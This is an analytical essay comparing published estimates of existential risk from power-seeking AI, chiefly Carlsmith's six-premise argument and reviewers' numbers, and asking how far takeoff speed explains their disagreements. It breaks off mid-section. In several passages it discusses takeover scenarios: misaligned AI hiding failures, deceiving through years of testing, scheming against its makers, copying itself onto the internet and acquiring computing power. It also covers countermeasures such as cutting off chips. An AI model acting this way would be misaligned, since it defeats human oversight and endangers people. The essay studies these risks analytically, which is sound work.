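In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. "Advanced" means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that they make plans and carry them out, and "strategically aware" means that they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

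1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use.
4. **High-impact failures:** some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
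5. **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these premises 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is 5.1 percent, which he reported as about 5 percent. A year later he raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

None of the premises mentions takeoff. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some earlier writers on an extremely rapid rise in AI abilities. He thinks it could matter a lot whether takeoff is fast, whether it involves an intelligence explosion and whether it leaves a single group far ahead. But he assumes none of these, and he thinks the danger can be serious without them.

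Carlsmith's 5 percent therefore doesn't assume a fast takeoff, but it isn't an estimate of the risk given a slow one, because his 40 percent for disempowerment covers every speed he considers possible. Quick scenarios seem to account for much of that 40 percent. When a reviewer asked how he imagined humanity losing power, he said he gave most weight to some group of AI systems gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or to misaligned systems all over the world gaining power in different ways within a fairly short period, such as under five years. He was more optimistic that people would notice a slow, piecemeal loss of power and work together to prevent it.

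### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probability for each premise. The twelve reviewers listed in a public table gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Nate Soares). A group of superforecasters later answered the same questions.

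Three reviewers' estimates are useful to compare with Carlsmith's. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) estimated 0.5 percent, and Ben Garfinkel, known for scrutinizing the classic arguments about AI risk, estimated 0.4 percent. Kokotajlo estimated 65 percent.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 30% | 77% |
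| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 30% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.52% | 0.41% | 44% |
| Overall answer | About 5% | About 0.5% | 0.4% | 65% |

### Turning ratios into shares

Each person's total is the product of their probabilities for the premises, so it makes sense to compare two people on a premise by dividing one probability by the other. Carlsmith's 65 percent for timelines is 2.6 times Aschenbrenner's 25 percent. His probability is 2 times Aschenbrenner's for disempowerment and 1.9 times for catastrophe. They agree on the other three premises, so those ratios are 1. The product of the ratios is 2.6 × 2 × 1.9 = 9.88, which is also the ratio between their totals.

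Shares have to add up, and ratios multiply. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With natural logarithms,

ln 9.88 = ln 2.6 + ln 2 + ln 1.9

2.29 ≈ 0.96 + 0.69 + 0.64

Dividing each term by 2.29 gives 42 percent for timelines, 30 percent for disempowerment and 28 percent for catastrophe. In general, if one person gives a premise probability p and the other gives it q, and their totals are P and Q,

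share of the premise = ln(p/q) / ln(P/Q)

Subtracting percentage points would be simpler, but the result would depend on whose estimate one started from. If Carlsmith adopted Garfinkel's 15 percent for alignment difficulty and kept his other numbers, his total would fall from 5.1 to 1.9 percent, closing 68 percent of the gap between them. If Garfinkel instead adopted Carlsmith's 40 percent, his total would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, closing only 14 percent of the gap. The logarithmic method gives this same disagreement a share of 39 percent from either starting point.

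The next table shows the shares for all three pairs. Some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Premise | Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith and Garfinkel | Kokotajlo and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 42% | 30% | 8% |
| Incentives | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0% | 39% | 29% |
| High-impact failures | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 11% | 40% |
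| Catastrophe | 28% | 9% | 1% |
| Ratio of the products | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.5 |

In each of these three pairs, one person's number is at least as high as the other's on every premise. The shares are harder to interpret when each person is higher on some premises. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, reached an overall estimate of 9 percent. He was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment and disempowerment but gave incentives only 50 percent. By the same method, alignment difficulty accounts for 100 percent of the gap between their estimates, disempowerment for 84 percent and incentives for minus 84 percent.

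The timelines estimates now look the least accurate, because AI progress since 2021 has made Aschenbrenner's 25 percent and Garfinkel's 30 percent look much too low. Timelines also have little to do with how takeoff or alignment would go once APS systems exist. Leaving that premise out turns each total into a probability of catastrophe given that APS systems are feasible by 2070. That probability is 7.9 percent for Carlsmith, 2.1 percent for Aschenbrenner, 1.4 percent for Garfinkel and 57 percent for Kokotajlo. Alignment difficulty then accounts for 55 percent of the gap between Carlsmith and Garfinkel and 32 percent of the gap between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith. It still accounts for none of the gap between Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner, which is split almost evenly between the disempowerment and catastrophe premises.

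### Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith on correction

Aschenbrenner expected correction to be much easier than the report assumed. He thought APS systems would appear in a world already full of other advanced AI, which people could use to contain a system that misbehaved. He also saw human society as a collection of misaligned agents who keep each other in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and he considers it very misaligned. Amazon is powerful and doesn't share humanity's overall goals. Yet competition and institutions restrain both, and he expected them to restrain AI too.

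He saw two ways this could fail. One was "foom", a sudden leap by a single system. He wrote that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could abruptly build an advanced APS system in a world like the present one. The other was years of deception by many AI systems at once. People might gradually hand over more control to systems that seemed harmless, until those systems could take the rest.

Aschenbrenner found the deception story hard to believe. The systems would have to behave well in every test and then through years of use. Rival countries would have to adopt the same or similar systems and put them in charge of their armed forces. The systems would also all have to go wrong in the same way and cooperate from the start, even though the American and Chinese militaries would have very strong reasons to make sure their AI would fight the other side's.

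Carlsmith replied that his main worry didn't depend on a single dominant AI or on foom. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine a world run by powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize the clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched, so they keep each other in check. But humans can't compete with any of them and are left with no power, and the future fills up with whatever produces clicks.

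Carlsmith therefore thought the outcome depended on whether people stayed competitive with misaligned systems. They might do so by building aligned APS systems that are just as capable. If they can't, they might still have other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, good computer security, control over computing power and a head start in weapons. Carlsmith thought these would help only temporarily, at best, if misaligned systems kept getting more capable. He suspected that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much these advantages would help.

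Their more detailed exchanges support this. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, even if alignment in general was hard. Carlsmith answered that getting a misaligned system to fight in a way people end up happy with is close to the alignment problem itself, and that people who want their system to win will be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy. Aschenbrenner proposed that the US Navy could stop chip shipments to a rogue AI and that missiles could destroy its data centers. Carlsmith pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might need only a small share of the world's supply to be a serious threat. It could also hide, buy or steal computing power, or persuade people to provide it.

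Aschenbrenner doubted that many different systems would all be misaligned in the same way. Carlsmith saw an obvious reason they might be. If nobody has worked out how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The systems wouldn't need to share goals or conspire, though he expected a lot of deception in such a world. He also didn't assume that AI systems would wait for people to hand them power. One might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, and people might never deal with it because they had too many other problems.

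He granted that speed and concentration matter. If takeoff was slower and many groups had powerful AI, he expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned systems that weren't yet overwhelmingly strong. He found this more comforting than a single bloc of AI systems united against humanity. He also thought one AI or group might well come to dominate across a range of takeoff speeds. Aschenbrenner's garage scenario seemed like a straw man to him, since an actor with a realistic lead might turn it into a decisive strategic advantage.

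Carlsmith's reply convincingly answers the claim that disempowerment needs foom or a coordinated deception, because his click-maximizers need neither. It does much less to show how likely such a world is. Aschenbrenner's examples are also weaker than they seem. The rivals and regulators that restrain China and Amazon are about as intelligent as the people who run them, and it's unclear whether restraint would work on something much more capable. But APS systems need only be better than the best humans at some important tasks, and human control of weapons, factories and chips could do a lot to restrain systems that are only somewhat better.

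### What the zero for alignment hides

Aschenbrenner's 50 percent estimate for catastrophe rests partly on his view that if people can usually stop an AI they badly want to stop, the takeovers that succeed will mostly be ones they didn't mind very much. As an example, he imagined an AI that maximizes economic output and understands what output really means, but neglects opera. He compared this to a disfavored political party winning power. He also thought AI might end up with better values than humans, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality.

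Carlsmith disagreed with both points. He thought that in most futures where AI disempowers humanity, people would have wanted to prevent it but couldn't. He also expected that an AI pushing economic output to extremes would break the link between output and human welfare. He worried that AI systems would have goals unrelated to anything people care about, which doesn't require them to be evil.

So the 28 percent share for catastrophe in this pair partly reflects the same argument about correction. Aschenbrenner says in his answers that he counted mainly catastrophic takeovers under disempowerment, and that he would have lowered his number for catastrophe if he had counted milder ones too. The split between the disempowerment and catastrophe premises is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and their combined share of 58 percent is more reliable.

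The zero for alignment difficulty also needs careful reading. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent, but said that the vast majority of it was for systems that are "subtly misaligned", with very little for systems that carry out a twenty-year deception. Carlsmith didn't think those were the main kinds of misalignment to consider. They agreed on the number while picturing different kinds of misalignment, and the difference appeared in their later estimates of how often misaligned systems would take over and how bad that would be. Some of the gap that the table assigns to disempowerment and catastrophe is therefore a disagreement about alignment.

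### Garfinkel on alignment difficulty

Garfinkel called alignment difficulty the most important point of disagreement, which fits its 39 percent share of the gap. He wasn't convinced that misaligned AI would seek power by default, and he explained why with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on opens up almost every possible future for the car, so it is the best move for the vast majority of goals. But people can easily train the car to leave the engine off by consistently penalizing it for starting the engine. Giving the car thousands more possible speeds would make starting the engine even more useful, but wouldn't make the training any harder.

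Garfinkel also imagined a robot that people train never to hurt anyone and never to use a fire exit. The training building has only one fire exit, so the robot learns to avoid just that door. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still won't hurt anyone. It is misaligned, since it does something its makers tried to prevent, but it doesn't seek power. He thought people giving feedback would have to reward increasingly terrible behavior over a long period to produce an AI that tries to conquer the world.

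Carlsmith worried more about an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power than about people rewarding behavior that looks bad. Each reward for such an AI's good behavior also strengthens its hidden plan. He admitted that this scenario is fairly specific and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. He also agreed that training hard against power-seeking might work even if an AI's goals were wrong in other ways, and counted this among his main reasons for optimism.

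Garfinkel thought it was still an open question where an AI that kills everyone falls between a plane crash and an exploding pair of pants. Crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail, so making planes safe takes a lot of work. Anyone can make pants explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making pants leads to an explosion. Where AI falls depends on what training does to it, which would be just as hard to work out if progress took twenty years or two. Of all the shares in the table, Garfinkel's 39 percent is the clearest measure of a disagreement about alignment.

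Takeoff speed still plays some part in Garfinkel's optimism. Carlsmith quotes a 2020 interview in which Garfinkel, like Shah, expected gradual progress to give people early warning of misalignment and plenty of time to work on it.

### Kokotajlo on failure and disempowerment

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith differ most over disempowerment, which they put at 95 and 40 percent, respectively. Disempowerment and high-impact failures together account for about 56 percent of the gap between the products of their premise probabilities. Alignment difficulty accounts for 29 percent.

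The 56 percent reflects more than takeoff speed. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that much of the optimism depends on warning shots, and that the world could fail to get suitable ones in many ways. A fast takeoff is one of them, but AI systems might also learn to hide their failures during a slow takeoff. He was also pessimistic about how well civilization would respond. People who expect governments and companies to waste their warnings can put disempowerment at 95 percent without expecting AI to improve especially quickly.

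Carlsmith connects this premise to takeoff more directly than he does any other. When he explains his 40 percent, he says that a trillion dollars of damage needn't lead to complete disempowerment, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". He also notes that when AI abilities rise very fast, a lead of a few months can become a much larger advantage in absolute terms.

### Where takeoff is hidden

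An estimate of the probability of disempowerment combines the probability of a fast takeoff with the probability of disempowerment after each kind of takeoff. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner published only the combined estimates, 40 and 20 percent. The table shows two invented explanations that fit both estimates exactly.

| Invented explanation | Forecaster | Chance of fast takeoff | Disempowerment if fast | Disempowerment if slow | Combined |
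|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree only about takeoff | Like Carlsmith | 50% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| They disagree only about takeoff | Like Aschenbrenner | 17% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| They agree about takeoff | Like Carlsmith | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| They agree about takeoff | Like Aschenbrenner | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% |

The whole 30 percent share for disempowerment would be due to takeoff if they disagreed only about takeoff, and none of it would be if they agreed about takeoff. We can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right, but the written exchange gives some guidance. Carlsmith said repeatedly that his main concern didn't require foom, and that they differed over whether people could stay competitive with many misaligned systems. That seems closer to the lower half of the table, in which they disagree about what happens after a slow takeoff. He also thought it plausible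 that one AI or group would come to dominate, so disagreement about takeoff, as in the upper half, probably explains some of the share.

Takeoff speed can also affect the earlier premises. Aschenbrenner expected dangerous systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, when people would have more experience and better tools for alignment. In a conversation with Soares, Carlsmith likewise said he expected years of work with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence about the real problem. If either became convinced that takeoff would last a few months, he would have reason to raise his estimate of alignment difficulty. Part of the gap that the method attributes to alignment would then be an effect of takeoff speed.

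### When the product isn't the estimate

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall answer was 65 percent. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, he explained that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because he distrusts estimates that multiply many stages. His overall answer is higher by a factor of about 1.5, which none of the premises accounts for. If the gap is measured from Carlsmith's 5.1 percent to Kokotajlo's 65 percent, this factor makes up 16 percent of it. The share for alignment difficulty then falls from 29 percent to 25 percent, and the combined share for failures and disempowerment from 56 percent to 47 percent.

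Garfinkel was surprised by how low the product of his six numbers was. Before multiplying them, he would have guessed a couple of percent, and he accepted that having so many premises might have biased the result downward. If his real estimate was 2 percent, Carlsmith's was 2.6 times as high, rather than 12.7 times. Their disagreement about alignment difficulty, a factor of 2.7, would then be enough to explain the entire gap. But some of Garfinkel's six numbers would also have to be too low, and the one for alignment could be among them. He also found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately, and would have preferred to go straight to disempowerment.

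Carlsmith's numbers are unstable too. He wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. That roughly tenfold range is about as large as the whole gap between his estimate and Aschenbrenner's, so small differences between the premises' shares of the gap mean very little.

### Soares's objection to multiplying premises

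Soares argued that Carlsmith's way of splitting up the argument lowers the estimate. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability of around a half. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6 percent, and multiplying three gives about 12.5 percent, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

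Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with only three premises. These were that APS systems become feasible (65 percent), that alignment is much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive (35 percent), and that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent, close to his original answer, though he admitted he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Soares gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and thought even that was probably too low. When he quickly put numbers on all six premises, he got 69 percent, and took the drop as a sign that the extra steps had biased him as well.

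Comparing the three-premise and six-premise versions provides a check on the logarithmic method. With three premises, alignment difficulty explains 35 percent of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, and the final premise explains 55 percent. With six, alignment difficulty explains 31 percent, and the last three premises together explain 50 percent. The shares shift by a few points, but in both versions what happens after misaligned systems are in use explains more of the gap than alignment difficulty does.

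Soares thought the remedy was to list the things that have to go right as well as the things that have to go wrong. Someone might say that humanity needs three things to survive and give them chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival is then only 22.5 percent, although each number looks moderate. Carlsmith replied that such a list works only if survival requires everything on it, and humanity might survive without one of the items.

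He also thought that multiplying probabilities is right for claims that have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. He considered three premises close to the minimum for AI risk: powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to deal with it.

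More fundamentally, Soares argued that the premises may share a cause. If something unexpected makes the early premises true, it will probably make the later ones likely too, and people tend to raise their probabilities for the later ones too little. Carlsmith agreed that a good argument should state such causes explicitly. He suggested three candidates: that Yudkowsky is right about things in general, that civilization is incompetent, and that takeoff is fast or concentrated. A fast takeoff could at once make alignment harder, failures larger and correction less likely, so its effect would be spread over several premises' shares of the gap.

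Carlsmith also asked Soares a question that avoids this problem: how would his pessimism change if takeoff were slower, or if a decisive strategic advantage were harder to gain? Carlsmith expected assumptions like these to be an important source of their disagreement.

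## Estimates that say what a slower takeoff would change

Soares did not say in his published exchange with Carlsmith how a slower takeoff would change his pessimism. He wrote that most of his hope for survival came from having more time than he expects. His three premises imply a 23 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070, and 15 of those 23 points come from dangerous AI not becoming feasible by then, which is extra time before a takeoff rather than during one. If such AI does become feasible, the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent on his other two premises, and he gave no separate figures for a fast and a slow takeoff.

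When the same author estimates the risk after both a fast and a slower takeoff, differences between people's views on alignment, companies and governments don't affect the comparison. Few authors have done this, and most of them change other things besides the speed.

### Shlegeris's threefold reduction

In the 2025 dispute over MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Shlegeris thought takeover would look "3x less likely" with a three-year window of near-human AI. His overall estimate in the same discussion was about 35 percent.

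Shlegeris's 35 percent is his overall estimate, so it covers futures with the three-year window as well as futures without it, and already includes some of the reduction. Dividing it by 3 to put his estimate of the risk after a slow takeoff at 12 percent would be right only if the 35 percent described a world without the window.

The most natural reading is that takeover is three times as likely without the window as with it. If *w* is the chance that there is no window, and *x* is the risk in that case, then

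0.35 = w·x + (1 − w)·x/3

Shlegeris gave no value for *w* in that exchange. The table shows what his two numbers would imply for several assumed values.

| Assumed chance of no window | Implied risk without a window | Implied risk with a window |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 18% |
| 70% | 44% | 15% |

The risk with a window ranges from about 12 percent, if he is sure there won't be a window, to 33 percent, if he is nearly sure there will be one.

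He may instead have meant that taking the window into account makes takeover look three times less likely than it does in MIRI's story. A threefold reduction from near certainty gives about a third, which is close to his 35 percent. On that reading, 35 percent is roughly his estimate for a slow takeoff, and his estimate for a fast one would have to be much higher. It isn't clear from a quick remark in a comment thread which he meant.

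His overall estimate has also changed by large factors. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, he admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI takeover is, because his estimate had once been far higher. His 2025 figure is about two to three times that range, so the supposed effect of a three-year window is about as large as the changes in his overall estimate.

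One of the essay's contributors wasn't convinced that a slower takeoff is better at all, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect the extra time to be enough. Neither gave a percentage, but both would presumably put the factor much closer to one than to three.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In that thread, Greenblatt estimated the chances of one way things could go well. He gave about a 60 percent chance that AI systems won't scheme, meaning secretly work against their makers, until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35 percent chance that this holds and that people also have a decent amount of time with such systems and successfully hand alignment research over to them.

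Dividing 35 by 60 gives a 58 percent chance of the second part, given the first. The second part needs both enough time and a successful handover, so Greenblatt must think each of these is at least 58 percent likely. If a slow takeoff guaranteed enough time, the 35 percent would rise by at most 25 points, to 60, and by less if the handover might still fail. This limit applies only to this path to a good outcome. Greenblatt thought things could also go well in less favorable conditions if people put in more effort, and extra time might help there too. Extra time might also raise the 60 percent by giving developers more chances to prevent scheming.

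A few weeks later he published estimates that come closer to a direct comparison. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is and how much time it buys:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
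- **Plan C:** the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate for Plan D, the closest to today's world, as about 45 percent. It calculates that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 percent, and attributes most of this reduction to political will, which would both get people to use safety measures and buy time.

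So the drop from 45 percent under Plan D to 7 percent under Plan A isn't due to a slower takeoff alone. Neither Plan D nor Plan E gains significant time, but the risk is 30 points higher under Plan E because hardly anyone is trying to reduce it, which suggests how much effort might matter. It would be surprising if effort made that much difference between Plans E and D but none between Plans D and A, where political will increases far more.

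In an online discussion about pausing AI, one participant put the chance of misaligned takeover at about 30 percent and thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by a half or a third, leaving 15 to 20 percent. The pause would begin once AI could automate all the work relevant to safety, and would happen only if takeoff was otherwise going to be very fast. It would give people two years at that stage instead of what might be a few months, and raise the share of effort going to safety from perhaps 7 percent to perhaps 70 percent.

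That is roughly ten times as long with ten times the share of effort going to safety, or a hundred times as much safety work at the stage where it matters most, but the participant still expected half or more of the risk to remain. Someone who gives these estimates thinks that time helps a lot, but that much of the danger comes from things a couple of years wouldn't fix.

### Kokotajlo's estimate for a planned slowdown

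*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, imagines the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project also calls this course Plan A, and recommends it without predicting it. Kokotajlo discussed it in July 2026 in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, with companies and countries racing each other. According to the interview's summary, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent if something like Plan A happens.

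These are different events, but total catastrophe should include any catastrophic loss of control, so Kokotajlo's probability of such a loss of control under Plan A can't be above about 15 percent. Going from over 50 percent to 15 or less is at least a 3.3-fold reduction.

He thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, because AI systems may hide their failures and developers may have to stop and redo their work several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers on their own. But if people first got a billion human-level AI researchers that were really aligned and worked at 100 times human speed, he finds it plausible that those researchers could finish in a few years. So the 15 percent depends on getting trustworthy help from AI as well as on the length of the takeoff.

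Plan A also changes much more than speed. Companies would have to publish their AI research, rivals in several countries would be allowed to catch up, and governments would be able to destroy new data centers if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the two countries already interested in such a deal, and those went much better on average. In roughly two cases, though, governments limited computing power without making the research open. Few people could work with the AI, alignment made little progress, and misaligned AI took over after a later administration removed the limits.

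The exercises suggest how people could waste the extra years a slow takeoff would give them, and how a slow takeoff could turn into a fast one. They can't measure the risk, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, makes this second point. During a slowdown the world keeps building computers, so if the deal fails, the race to superintelligence could be faster than if nobody had slowed down. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, he supposes that the risk of extinction is 10 percent if software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, and argues that the extra computing power could create one and make takeover far more likely. He assumes the 10 percent for the sake of argument, so it shouldn't be counted as his estimate. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, and that how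 much people know about alignment should affect it.

Davidson's objection also affects how to read Kokotajlo's number, which is the probability of catastrophe if governments *try* to slow AI down. That includes attempts that fail and end in a fast takeoff. If the failed attempts are more dangerous, his number should be higher than the probability of catastrophe in a slow takeoff.

The table compares the three authors. The reductions for Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are calculated from their estimates.

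| Author | Faster case | Slower case | Reduction in risk | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | No long window with near-human AI | Three years with near-human AI | About 3-fold | Nothing he mentions |
| Greenblatt | 45% for takeover (Plan D) | 7% for takeover (Plan A) | 6.4-fold | Political will and safety effort |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for loss of control | About 15% for any total catastrophe | At least 3.3-fold | Openness, more competitors, a US–China deal |

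All three think the slower case is much safer. They know each other's work well, and all think that human-level AI could do a great deal of alignment research. Someone who rejects that idea would expect a smaller reduction in risk. For example, a commenter on *AI 2040* gave a 98 percent chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control if the main AI companies carry on roughly as they have, and thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would hardly lower the risk.

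### Shah, Byrnes and Garfinkel

Shah's case for optimism relies on gradual progress, but separate percentages from him for a fast and a slow takeoff are hard to find. He gave a 90 percent chance of safety without specifying a takeoff speed, and later said that at another time of day he might have answered 80 or 95, though probably not 70 or 99.

Writing in 2021 about AI that learns from rewards, Byrnes considered a fast takeoff worse than a slow one. He expected a slow takeoff to bring a decade or two of increasingly bad accidents, probably ending in an irreversible catastrophe because people couldn't coordinate to prevent it. If "probably" means more than 50 percent, he must think catastrophe is less than twice as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, since no probability can exceed 100 percent.

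In a question-and-answer session, Garfinkel estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent. He had earlier said his estimate fell by an order of magnitude when he lost confidence in the classic arguments for AI risk. Many of those arguments assume a sudden jump to superintelligence, but he was also rejecting claims about how training shapes an AI's goals. The tenfold fall therefore reflects his views on both takeoff and alignment difficulty, and he didn't separate their effects there.

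### Working back from a total

Most forecasters publish only a total. If they have also said how likely a fast takeoff is, readers can work out which pairs of conditional estimates would fit. Writing T for the total, w for the chance of a fast takeoff, and f and s for the risks after a fast and a slow one, the formula for the total rearranges to

s = (T − w·f) / (1 − w)

Christiano has published estimates of 22 percent for AI takeover and about 30 percent for a fast takeoff. He hasn't published f, the probability of AI takeover given a fast takeoff, so calculating s, the probability given a slow one, requires assuming a value for f. If f is 50 percent, fast takeoff accounts for 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 of the 22 points. The other 7 points come from slow takeoff, which has a probability of 70 percent, so s is 0.07/0.70, or 10 percent. Other values of f give very different results.

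| Assumed risk after a fast takeoff | Implied risk after a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 22% | 22% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 73% | 0% |

If Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is at least as dangerous as a slow one, his published numbers only show that his estimate assuming a slow takeoff is between 0 and 22 percent.

His risk after a fast takeoff can't be above 73 percent, because 30 percent of anything higher would exceed his total of 22 percent. So if both inputs still held in 2023, he didn't share Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster after a fast takeoff, at least if "fast" is defined by his own doubling test. He also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagines. With that narrower meaning of "fast", he could put the risk at 95 percent and still reach a total of 22 percent if the risk in all other futures were between 4 and 14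 percent.

His 30 percent probability of a fast takeoff is also more than a year older than his 22 percent estimate of overall risk, and that gap matters about as much as the missing estimate. Assuming a 50 percent risk in the fast case, the implied risk in the slow case would be 15 percent instead of 10 if his probability of a fast takeoff had fallen to 20 percent by April 2023, and about 3 percent if it had risen to 40 percent.

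High total estimates can be more informative about the risk after a slow takeoff. If T is the total probability of catastrophe and w is the probability of a fast takeoff, the risk after a slow takeoff is at least (T − w)/(1 − w). It equals that minimum if a fast takeoff is always fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares call a very fast takeoff decently likely. If that means 80 percent, a total of 95 percent implies a risk of at least 75 percent after a slow takeoff. If it means 95 percent, the minimum is zero, and the same total alone gives no information about the risk after a slow takeoff.

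The same method also works for an estimate by a participant in an online discussion. They put the chance of doom this century at about 80 percent if human-level AI arrives before 2035, without allowing for the chance that their whole picture is wrong. They found a fast takeover and a continuous takeoff with many AI systems both plausible, with no decisive evidence for either. If that means even odds, their estimate implies a risk of at least 60 percent after a continuous takeoff, because the risk after a fast takeover can't exceed 100 percent. Ruling out a fast takeover would therefore lower their estimate by at most 20 points.

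### Dividing a gap between takeoff and risk

Even with every conditional estimate available, the share of a gap between two people's estimates that comes from takeoff depends on how it is calculated. Suppose Person A has the numbers just worked out for Christiano with an assumed 50 percent, and Person B is nearly sure of both a fast takeoff and a catastrophe. Each middle row of the table changes only one part of A's view to match B's.

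| | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| A with B's view of takeoff | 95% | 50% | 10% | 48% |
| A with B's view of the risks | 30% | 98% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Person B | 95% | 98% | 90% | 97.6% |

The gap between A and B is 75.6 points. If A adopts B's view of takeoff first, the total rises by 26 points, or 34 percent of the gap. If A adopts B's view of the risks first, the total rises to 92.4 percent, and then adopting B's view of takeoff adds only 5.2 points, or 7 percent of the gap.

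The order matters because the effect of raising the chance of a fast takeoff by 65 points depends on whose risks are used. With A's risks, catastrophe is 40 points more likely after a fast takeoff than after a slow one, so the rise adds 26 points (0.65 × 40) to the overall risk. With B's, it is only 8 points more likely, so the rise adds 5.2 points (0.65 × 8).

Averaging the two orders attributes 15.6 points, or 21 percent of the gap, to takeoff and the other 79 percent to the risks. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, gives shares that add up to 100 percent without anyone having to choose an order. Starting from A, changing only takeoff adds 26 points and changing only the risks adds 70.4. Together that is 96.4 points, 20.8 more than the whole gap. Either change could account for this overlap, and averaging assigns half of it to each. The 21 percent is therefore a convention,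 and the range from 7 to 34 percent is more informative about how these two people differ.

The logarithmic method doesn't avoid the problem, because it works only when the total is a product of the premises' probabilities, and here the total is the sum of two branches.

A and B differ most over how likely catastrophe is after a slow takeoff. If A changed only that probability, from 10 to 90 percent, A's total would rise from 22 to 78 percent. If B changed it from 90 to 10 percent, B's total would fall only from 97.6 to 93.6 percent, because B thinks a slow takeoff is so unlikely. If both assumed a slow takeoff, their estimates would be 10 and 90 percent. That 80-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between their current totals.

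## What surveys of researchers and forecasters can show

The comparisons so far rely on a few well-known people, many of whom argue with one another. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of others. If expecting a fast takeoff raises people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, survey respondents who expect one should tend to give higher estimates than those who don't. Some researchers have asked about both, but have mostly reported the answers separately.

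### Takeoff and catastrophe as separate questions

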